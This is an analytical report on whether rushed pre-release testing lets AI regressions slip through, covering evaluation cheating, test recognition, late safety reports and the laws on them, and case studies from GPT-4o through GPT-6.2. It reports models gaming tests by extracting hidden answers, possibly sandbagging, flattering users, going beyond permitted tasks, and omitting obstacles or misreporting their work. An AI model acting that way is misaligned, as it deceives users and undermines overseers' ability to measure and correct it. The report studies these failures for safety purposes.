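Evaluators with good access to a model can still fail to get a clear answer. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer restrictions. It could also read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risk. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, or how long a task it could manage.

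The model cheated so often that the estimate of its time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40. When METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400. When METR counted them as successes, it exceeded 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

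Running the same tasks for another month would probably have produced more cheating. Discarding the dishonest attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed. Extra time would have helped only if METR had used it to close the loopholes or write new tasks. METR also suspects that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so testers would have to investigate that too.

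METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That evidence may be enough for a decision about catastrophic risk, but it is weaker than METR's own measurement would be.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from ordinary use. In every group of traditional tests, it classified at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones. It often recognised the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

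A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals), GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment in 26.8 per cent of runs. If testers discarded those runs, they would need about 37 per cent more runs to keep the same sample size, which software can do quickly. The harder problem is that the model may also have recognised the test in some of the remaining runs without writing it down.

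Testers therefore have to make their scenarios more realistic, and much of that work is manual. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers rewrote scenarios one by one and added software that rejected implausible behaviour by the simulated user. Together these changes reduced signs that models recognised the test by a median of 47.3 per cent among Claude models. But they also made the opportunities for misconduct harder to notice, and some models missed them. Someone then has to read the transcripts to check whether a model passed up an opportunity or never noticed it.

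Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri real instructions, tools and code from deployed systems. In tests for reward hacking, the share of transcripts that passed for real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, so unrealistic tests do not always give the wrong answer, but researchers had to build the more realistic version to find that out. A later project, *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, tripled the realism score with other methods and found that using more computing power to revise the scenarios improved it further. Some of the computing time that automation saves may therefore be needed to make the tests realistic.

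### Debugging the tests in a hurry

Automated tests also depend on software that can break, and people may have to repair it shortly before a launch. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the card, the company admits there that it used the model to debug the software that evaluates it. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities", a passage thezvi also quotes.

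Neither account mentions any sign that Opus 4.6 tampered with its tests. The developer itself acknowledged that a lack of time may have weakened its testing. thezvi also objects that Claude models did most of the evaluating with little human supervision, while outside testers had only days.

Automation makes such a mistake more harmful, because a faulty automated grader can distort every result it produces, while a tired reader may misjudge a few dozen transcripts. A second engineer or an older model could check the repairs, but this would use up some of the time automation saved.

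## What late or missing safety reports show

Outsiders know about Anthropic's hurried debugging only because the company described it in a system card. When a developer releases a model without a card, outsiders have to guess what testing it did. The developer may have left its testing unfinished, as critics often conclude, but it may also have finished its tests without writing them up, or it may believe that its promises to publish don't cover the release.

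In most cases, dated records would show why a report was late or missing. If logs from before the launch contain the results the developer later published, and those results come from the released version, only the writing was late. If outside testers received the model after the launch, at least their part of the testing was unfinished at launch. A developer that considers a release exempt would probably say so at the time and treat similar releases the same way. Developers seldom publish their logs, so outsiders mostly have to rely on public statements and the late reports themselves.

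A late report by itself is fairly weak evidence of unfinished testing, because reports can also be late for innocent reasons. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers leave testing unfinished in 20 per cent of launches, and that reports are late in 90 per cent of those launches and 30 per cent of the others. A late report would then raise the chance of unfinished testing from 20 to about 43 per cent.

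### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. On 2 April, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The tests included "assurance evaluations", which people outside the development team carry out to inform release decisions.

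The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the report was missing because this was an "experimental" release, meant to collect feedback from a limited group of users. She said Google would publish a model card at the production launch. But TIME reported that Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days before she spoke.

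Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) gives its length as six pages, while TIME gives it as eight. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the document "meager" and noted that it lacked red-teaming results. He thought this suggested that Google hadn't finished testing, but said Google might instead have the results and be withholding them until it released the model to all users.

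On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page account of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It mentioned outside testers for the first time but didn't name them. A longer technical report followed in late June.

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking promises made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In their open letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), they rejected the "experimental" label because a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed. They asked Google to define deployment this way, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say who tested each model and when. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach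 of trust’*. Google also told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the March release.

PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* says that Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, and explicitly broke its promise to explain what part governments played. The second charge is stronger, because Google had failed to answer direct questions about the British institute in April. The first charge relies on the report being late and not mentioning outside testers, but neither fact shows what Google's own staff had done to assess risks by 25 March.

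### What Google knew at the launch

Google said within days that it did not yet consider a report due, and the evidence best supports this explanation for the delay. It fits the company's wider practice. According to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. But this explains only the missing report. The British institute tested the model after the launch, and Google has not shown when it ran its own tests for dangerous capabilities.

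Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (version of 9 May 2025) suggests another possibility, that Google did not think it needed complete results for this model before launching it. Google defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, and sets alert thresholds well below them. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next scheduled tests will reach the critical level. It wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach that level. Under these rules, Google could have launched Gemini 2.5 first and tested it later without considering its testing unfinished.

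The results show the risk in that approach. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. It solved 11 of 28 medium challenges and 4 of 12 hard ones in a new set of hacking tests. Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level, as it had forecast, but warned that a revision in the next few months might reach that level, and promised to test more often.

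Google released an updated version on 6 May and revised the card three days later, so this time the report was only slightly late. However, it was based on less testing. Google repeated some of the cyber tests and ran assurance evaluations for child safety, but otherwise relied heavily on the March version's results. Publication speed is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer tested.

### Four more late or missing reports

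| Release | Report | Developer's account | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 8 August, 87 days later | Final round of catastrophic-risk tests came before launch | Mixed: those tests were done, but outside testing continued |
| Deep Research, February 2025 | 22 days later | "Rigorous safety testing" before release | Finished but not written up, on OpenAI's word |
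| GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | None | "Not a frontier model" | Not regarded as covered |
| Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August, 42 days later | An adviser said that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities | Unclear |

GPT-4o had the longest delay. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had tested for catastrophic risks throughout development, with "a final sweep before model launch". This agrees with the *Washington Post*'s account of a hurried week. But METR and Apollo tested the model only after OpenAI launched the text version, and red teamers were still working on the version for software developers when the card came out. Much of the card deals with the voice feature, which OpenAI had held back in May. Waiting for voice could explain much of the delay, though OpenAI could have published a shorter card on text and images at launch.

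OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o 87 days after releasing the model. It had rated the model's text "medium" for persuasion, just above "low", because in 3 of 12 comparisons GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's political opinions more than professional human writing did. A medium rating allowed the launch, so an earlier report might not have changed the decision, but it would have let outsiders examine the borderline result while the model was new.

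There is less evidence about Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI described its testing as rigorous and published the system card 22 days after the release. Without dates for the tests, the delay is consistent with either slow writing or some late testing.

OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, which it released two days after GPT-4.1, did better on many benchmarks. It appears never to have issued a system card for the model, which it retired from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's argument has some merit, because the White House commitments of 2023 covered major releases more powerful than the state of the art. But Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4.1* at the launch that the model did better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding tests, and Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside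 OpenAI could tell whether it was also more dangerous than GPT-4o.

The exemption makes even less sense for regressions, because a model can behave worse than the one it replaces without being the most capable in the world. Researchers led by Owain Evans found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o after training on insecure computer code, according to AiNews' *Tests Suggest OpenAI’s GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o*. The result applies to models retrained on bad material, not to ordinary use. Still, readers would look for this kind of comparison in a system card, and it came from outside researchers instead.

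Elon Musk's company xAI gave no public reason for releasing Grok 4 without a report, and it didn't answer Fortune's questions. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had done no safety testing and said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The company had not joined the White House promises, but it had signed the Seoul ones.

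xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, although TIME was still reporting on 29 August that no safety report existed. It was xAI's first model card, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. A first card takes longer to prepare than a tenth, which could account for some of the 42 days. But the card doesn't date its tests either, so Hendrycks's statement remains the main evidence that any took place before the launch.

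### Reports published on time

A punctual safety report does not reliably indicate long testing. OpenAI published system cards on launch day for GPT-4.5, for o3 and o4-mini, and for GPT-5, but some of o3's testers told the *Financial Times* that they had less than a week to test it. GPT-4o's report was almost three months late, although its red teamers had about ten weeks before launch.

Google and xAI published model cards more promptly later in 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is dated 19 September and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, the days those models launched. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's cards, shows that it last updated the cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the days it launched those models, so both cards must have existed by then. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, but the list shows only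 that it updated the model's card on 13 October, not when it first published the card.

Model cards published on time can still leave out information readers need. One commenter on a post by thezvi about the Gemini 3 model card complained that Google had not named its outside testers. They argued that named testers could at least confirm Google's basic claims on release day, even if their full reports took longer. The British parliamentarians had asked for the same names three months earlier.

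### What outsiders cannot check in the meantime

Whatever the reason for a late report, outsiders can't check for regressions at launch without it. They need the old and new models' scores on the same tests, and they need to know which versions the developer compared. They can run their own tests, as Evans's group did, but these take time and can't reproduce the developer's private tests. Meanwhile, users move to the new model, and the developer may withdraw the old one.

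A late report may also describe a different product from the one people first used. Soon after Grok 4's launch, users found that it searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own on political subjects. xAI rewrote the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to correct this and other faults. Grok 4's model card covers the versions "now available" in August, and in it xAI credits the system prompt with much of their good behaviour, including a refusal rate of almost 100 per cent for harmful requests. The card doesn't show how the July version would have scored, or whether it was worse than Grok 3.

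Microsoft could partially check Grok 4 because it ran its own tests of the model for its Azure cloud service. It found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it evaluated and offered there. This finding can help customers choose between companies, but it isn't evidence of a regression without a comparison to an earlier Grok model.

Even when a company publishes a model card, its choice of which earlier model to compare against matters. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google compared the model's everyday safety scores with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, skipping the 2.0 generation. Google also warned that its tests had changed, so readers couldn't directly compare the new scores with those in earlier cards. Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore have been safer than Gemini 1.5 Pro but less safe than Gemini 2.0 without anyone outside Google being able to tell.

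OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is more useful because it compares the new reasoning model with o3 and the new faster model with GPT-4o, so readers could look for declines on release day. The old models' scores come from their latest versions, which is the right choice for users about to switch. But if an update had already made o3 worse, GPT-5 would have had an easier standard to meet. Comparing it with the original o3 as well would have exposed any gradual decline.

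OpenAI also set up a website in May 2025 to publish safety scores between launches, covering false statements, harmful content and resistance to attempts to get round the rules. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* described it as a response to claims that the company was not taking safety seriously. Such a site could provide the missing safety results when a developer updates a model without issuing a new card, if it keeps the old scores and tests.

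### From promises to laws

At the White House in July 2023, Google, OpenAI and others agreed to publish reports on their most powerful new models, including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. In Seoul they promised to be open about how they assessed risks and to explain any role that governments and other outsiders played. Both sets of promises were voluntary and neither included a deadline for publication, so developers could easily delay. This is why the parliamentarians asked Google for a timetable.

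California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

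GPT-4o's 87-day delay would be hard to defend under SB 53. An "experimental" launch might be more open to dispute, because the law does not count sharing a model as deployment when the developer does it mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate the model. A company could claim that it was collecting feedback, as Google did in 2025, but that would be hard to sustain for a product open to hundreds of millions of people.

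In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own published framework required, not that a report was late. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The dispute shows how the law holds a company to its own rules, including any it sets for testing before release.

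Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice, which also contains the 20-business-day standard for evaluators, must send a detailed model report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the European market. They may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if they act in good faith and supply an interim one. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. Regulators may therefore have a full account on launch day while independent researchers have none. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

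Both sets of rules focus on severe harm. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A developer could publish everything the law requires, on time, without disclosing that its new chatbot flatters users more than the old one did.

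## Would more testing time have caught the known failures?

Publication dates show when a developer wrote up its tests, but not what another week of testing would have found. To estimate that, we can look at failures that later became public and identify which of the five steps for catching a regression went wrong: having a suitable test, running it on the right version, finishing it, understanding the result or acting on it. In most of the known cases, either there was no suitable test or the developer didn't act on the result.

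### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

The best-documented case is the update that made ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025. OpenAI routinely updated GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, with five major updates in about a year. After withdrawing this one, OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

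One of the changes added a new reward signal, a score that steers training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found cases in which memory made the flattery worse, but no evidence that this happened broadly.

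Changes that are harmless separately can cause problems together, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If training counts only the main signal, the candid answer wins 8 to 5. One change moves a fifth of the weight to user approval, and the candid answer still wins, 7.2 to 5.8. A second change moves another fifth, and the flattering answer wins 6.6 to 6.4. Engineers who tested each change separately would have seen nothing wrong. They could find the problem only by testing the combined model, which doesn't exist until late in the process, when little time is left.

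OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally gave good results, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

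Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported, including praise for someone who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

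The system prompt was part of the remedy, but it may also have been part of the fault. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". If testers used a different message, they did not test exactly what users received. OpenAI does not discuss this possibility in its explanations.

### What employees told the *New York Times*

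Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the same events for the *New York Times* in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their account confirms the main sequence of good scores, satisfied users, uneasy staff and a hasty reversal, but differs from OpenAI's on how much the company knew beforehand.

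According to their account, engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, a version that staff came to call HH stood out. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, then found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

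This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI meant a formal objection in the launch review and the Slack channel held only a discussion among colleagues. But a team that sets up a channel for a problem has probably named the problem. Three people agreeing on a specific detail is fairly good evidence, and OpenAI had a reason to make the warning sound vaguer than it was. But the employees also had a reason to make themselves look far-sighted, and the newspaper did not quote any of the messages.

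OpenAI also left out how much it valued regular use, and explained the launch by saying that users had liked the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT. A model can do well on that measure by flattering people, so HH may have scored well because it flattered users.

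The accounts differ most over the version that OpenAI restored, a late March release that staff called GG. OpenAI said it had "more balanced responses", but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was sycophantic too. Altman wrote after the HH launch that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

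So HH was the second step in a decline, and a test that compared it only with GG would have understated the total decline. There had also been warnings about the earlier step. In March, Altman and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of psychological distress.

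The version OpenAI restored may have done more harm than HH, the one it withdrew. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was available for less than a week, so it can hardly account for most of them. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August, and some users then complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend.

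### Would a delay have stopped it?

More days with the same tests would probably have strengthened the case for launching HH, because they would have made the existing measurements more precise without measuring anything new. If 50 per cent of users returned daily to the old version and 51 per cent to the new one, the difference could easily be chance with 10,000 users on each version, but it would be very unlikely to be chance with 100,000 on each. Managers would then have firmer evidence in favour of the more flattering model.

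OpenAI had months to finish a sycophancy test, so the short final testing period also doesn't explain why it lacked one. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Georgetown Law points to two public sets of test questions that OpenAI could have used, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's own test was already in progress. The public tests might not have caught HH's excessive praise for ordinary ideas, because much of the early research studied a slightly different fault, agreeing with opinions or mistakes that users had stated.

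There is still a good argument that time mattered. By the employees' account, Model Behavior had a specific suspicion, and two people reading answers from HH and GG for a day or two could probably have confirmed a large rise in flattery. The order of the checks made this harder, because the people most likely to notice the fault seem to have been among the last to see the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe Model Behavior's trial as one more test after the A/B results had already produced a favourite.

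OpenAI's own words partly support this argument. The company hesitated to act on subjective warnings "only", which suggests that it would have given more weight to a measured rise in sycophancy. Even a few days' delay might have given it time to measure one.

OpenAI's actions after it withdrew HH suggest that measuring sycophancy might not have been enough to stop the launch. By then the company knew that GG was also too sycophantic, but kept it for its other strengths. Before the launch, a bad sycophancy score for HH would have had to outweigh better intelligence scores, happier users and more frequent visits. However, HH was worse than GG, and OpenAI did give it up once the public complaints became loud. A delay would therefore have given the testers a reasonable chance of proving their point, but a smaller chance of stopping the launch.

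Nobody has shown that OpenAI shortened the testing of this update. Neither the company nor the *Times* says how many days testers had. Georgetown Law argues that OpenAI released the update prematurely, and discusses it alongside the *Financial Times* report on reduced testing, the departure of safety staff and the late safety reports. Its direct evidence about the update is the missing sycophancy test, the faulty system message, the testers' doubts, and an admission by Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. All of this is consistent with haste, but OpenAI could have made the same mistakes on a longer schedule if its priorities had been the same.

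After the withdrawal, OpenAI mainly promised to change who could stop a launch, by letting testers' impressions block one even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback, and that trial could add time to the process.

### o3's invented answers

OpenAI released o3 nine days before the GPT-4o rollout finished. Some o3 testers had less than a week, which makes o3 a likely place to find regressions if short testing hides them. OpenAI reported a large regression in o3 in the system card it published at launch, so short testing did not hide that one.

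The test, PersonQA, uses factual questions about people to measure how often a model answers correctly and how often it hallucinates. The card gives both rates. The last row of this table is 100% minus both rates, assuming they are shares of all the questions, as their totals suggest.

| PersonQA result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
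| Remainder, presumably unanswered | 37% | 8% | 16% |

The rate of invented answers doubled between o1 and o3. OpenAI said this was because o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong. The figures partly support this. For every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, giving 12 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. But o3's answers were also less reliable, with about 36 per cent wrong, compared with 25 per cent for o1. It may have attempted harder questions that o1 left alone, but a user still had more reason to doubt an answer about a person from o3 than one from o1.

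On SimpleQA, a broader test with four thousand short questions, the rise was much smaller, from 44 to 51 per cent. OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to understand the cause. It expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world. The card compares o4-mini with the much larger o1 rather than with o3-mini, the earlier small model, so readers can't tell whether o4-mini was a regression.

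The testers of o3 had a suitable hallucination test, finished it and published a clear result, so they did not need more time to find the problem. They did not fully understand the result, and it did not stop the launch. OpenAI gave no particular reason for going ahead, but at the time it used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress. More testing time might have helped OpenAI fix the problem, but a fix can take months when the developer doesn't know the cause.

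The same card contains a possible regression that its summary omits. OpenAI wrote that o3 refused harmful requests about as well as o1, and both models averaged 0.92 on the harder set of requests. However, the score for threatening hate speech fell from 0.91 with o1 to 0.82 with o3, while the score for self-harm instructions rose from 0.85 to 1. The drop may be noise. OpenAI does not give the number of hate speech prompts, but another category in the card has only 30, and in a category that small the drop would amount to about three answers. Software could put several hundred more prompts to both models within hours, so even a short testing schedule leaves time to check whether the drop is real.

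### Regressions in the GPT-5 series

Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, like sycophancy, got past testing because nobody had a test for it. Researchers found it only by replaying that release later. At least one tester warned about sycophancy before launch, but it seems none warned about calculator hacking, so a delay would have helped only if somebody had happened to look where it occurred.

Before publishing its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* for the GPT-5.2 models on 11 December 2025, OpenAI noticed a decline in GPT-5.2 Instant's results on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The company had removed from the test the examples that all its models handled safely, because these no longer showed differences between models. Removing them makes regressions easier to detect, since hundreds of easy passes can hide a few new failures.

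The faster model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant, while the reasoning model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, scored higher than its predecessor. OpenAI found that the grading software had caused some of Instant's apparent errors. The rest seemed to reflect a real regression in how the model handled some requests for illicit advice, which OpenAI said it "will investigate for future updates".

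OpenAI's partial defence was that GPT-5.2 Instant still did better than the October version of GPT-5 Instant. The second of two updates had undone only part of the improvement from the first. That may be acceptable if the model is better in other ways, but it depends on how serious the remaining failures were, which nobody can know before the investigation.

A shortage of time is a plausible explanation here. Staff had a suitable test, a result and enough understanding to separate the grading errors from the real ones. They postponed the diagnosis and the repair, and a later launch would have given them time for both. But OpenAI chose to launch with the question open, and it might have done so even with another two weeks. Disclosing a regression like this informs users of the risk without reducing it.

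### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI has also stopped a release because its tests showed a decline. On 28 September 2026 it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

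According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems at OpenAI, told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name. She also said the model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slacken when a task became difficult. This may help to explain the decline, because a model that persists through obstacles may also continue when it should ask for permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* presents this as a choice between a more persistent model and one that avoids unauthorised actions.

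OpenAI had a good baseline for detecting the decline in GPT-6.1. When it released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, it reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope on a new set of alignment tests. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI had therefore recently measured the behaviour that got worse in GPT-6.1, and its testers did not need to discover a new kind of failure.

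All five steps worked this time, but it isn't clear that longer testing was the reason. OpenAI has not published how long it tested GPT-6.1. It had better tests than in April 2025 and was more willing to act on the results. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI also stopped the launch after the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, when another misbehaving model would have been especially embarrassing, and it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. In a calmer year, or without a recent model to sell, it might have launched GPT-6.1 despite the same test results.

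OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company used the interval to establish stronger safeguards. It also paused training of its most capable systems for part of that time, so it did not have the full 50 days to repair the model.

The extra weeks did not remove every regression. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on launch day and quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new Astra and a companion model, Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault, which Jain described as "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". OpenAI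 may have greatly reduced that fault between the two versions, or it may have accepted a similar one in milder form. Outsiders can't tell which without scores for GPT-6.1.

Testers also found that both new models were easier to jailbreak in some respects. Before launch, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, which thezvi says partly solved the problem. OpenAI had not managed to make a repair before launching GPT-5.2 Instant. GPT-6 Astra had already gone through regression tests against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, so the company was used to looking for old failures.

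GPT-6.2 Astra's scores also fell slightly on one group of OpenAI's tests for dangerous biology abilities, and it was still unclear after testing whether those abilities had declined. Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and did less well than it could have. This is possible, since the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, but the groups may also have tested different skills. More time could have helped if the testers had used it to compare their methods, and thezvi complains that there was too little curiosity about the scores that fell.

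### Where each case broke down

Every case in the table below comes from OpenAI, so the cases may reflect that company's habits more than the industry's. Users or researchers discovered some of the failures after launch, and these show what testing missed. Testing caught the declines reported in system cards, so they can't show what more testing would have caught. The table also leaves out any regression that neither testers nor users have identified. Slow, subtle regressions are the most likely to be missing, and they are also the ones that long testing is best able to find.

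| Case | Kind of regression | Step that failed | Was time plausibly the limit? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version: flattery | Known when OpenAI restored the version in April, and accepted | The decision | No, for the choice to restore it | Moderate: Altman's post and employees' accounts |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 update: flattery | Testers suspected it, but OpenAI launched | No suitable test, and the warning did not change the decision | Partly: a short delay could have let staff measure what they suspected | Good on events, weak on time, since the length of testing is unknown |
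| o3: invented answers | Measured, disclosed and accepted | The decision, with the cause not understood | Not for finding it, possibly for repairing it | Strong: published scores |
| GPT-5.1: calculator hacking | Unnoticed at launch | No suitable test | Unlikely: the method that found it did not yet exist | Good: OpenAI's later analysis |
| GPT-5.2 Instant: jailbreaks | Measured, disclosed and left for later | The decision | Yes, for diagnosis and repair | Moderate: OpenAI's statement that it would investigate later |
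| GPT-6.1 Astra: deception and exceeding its scope | Measured before launch | None: OpenAI stopped the release | No | Moderate: statements by a named official, but no scores |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: jailbreaks | Measured and partly repaired | None in detection, but the repair was incomplete | Possibly, for a fuller repair | Moderate: OpenAI's summary, as thezvi quotes it |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: omitted obstacles | Measured, disclosed and accepted | The decision | Unclear: OpenAI had 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1 | Moderate on the decline, weak on the reason |

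## Do regressions become more frequent under release pressure?

A few known failures from one company can't show whether rushing makes regressions more common. Finding out would require running the same tests on many releases, some rushed and some not, and no published study appears to have done this for AI models. Some researchers have compared the safety of successive versions, but they did not relate it to how long developers had tested each one. Others have measured the effects of rushing in drug approval and web browser development.

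### Safety from one version to the next

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) comes closest to counting regressions. To test whether AI agents break rules to reach a target, its researchers ran the same 40 scenarios on an older and a newer model from each of nine product families. A panel of four judges scored the results. The newer model broke rules less often in five families and more often in four.

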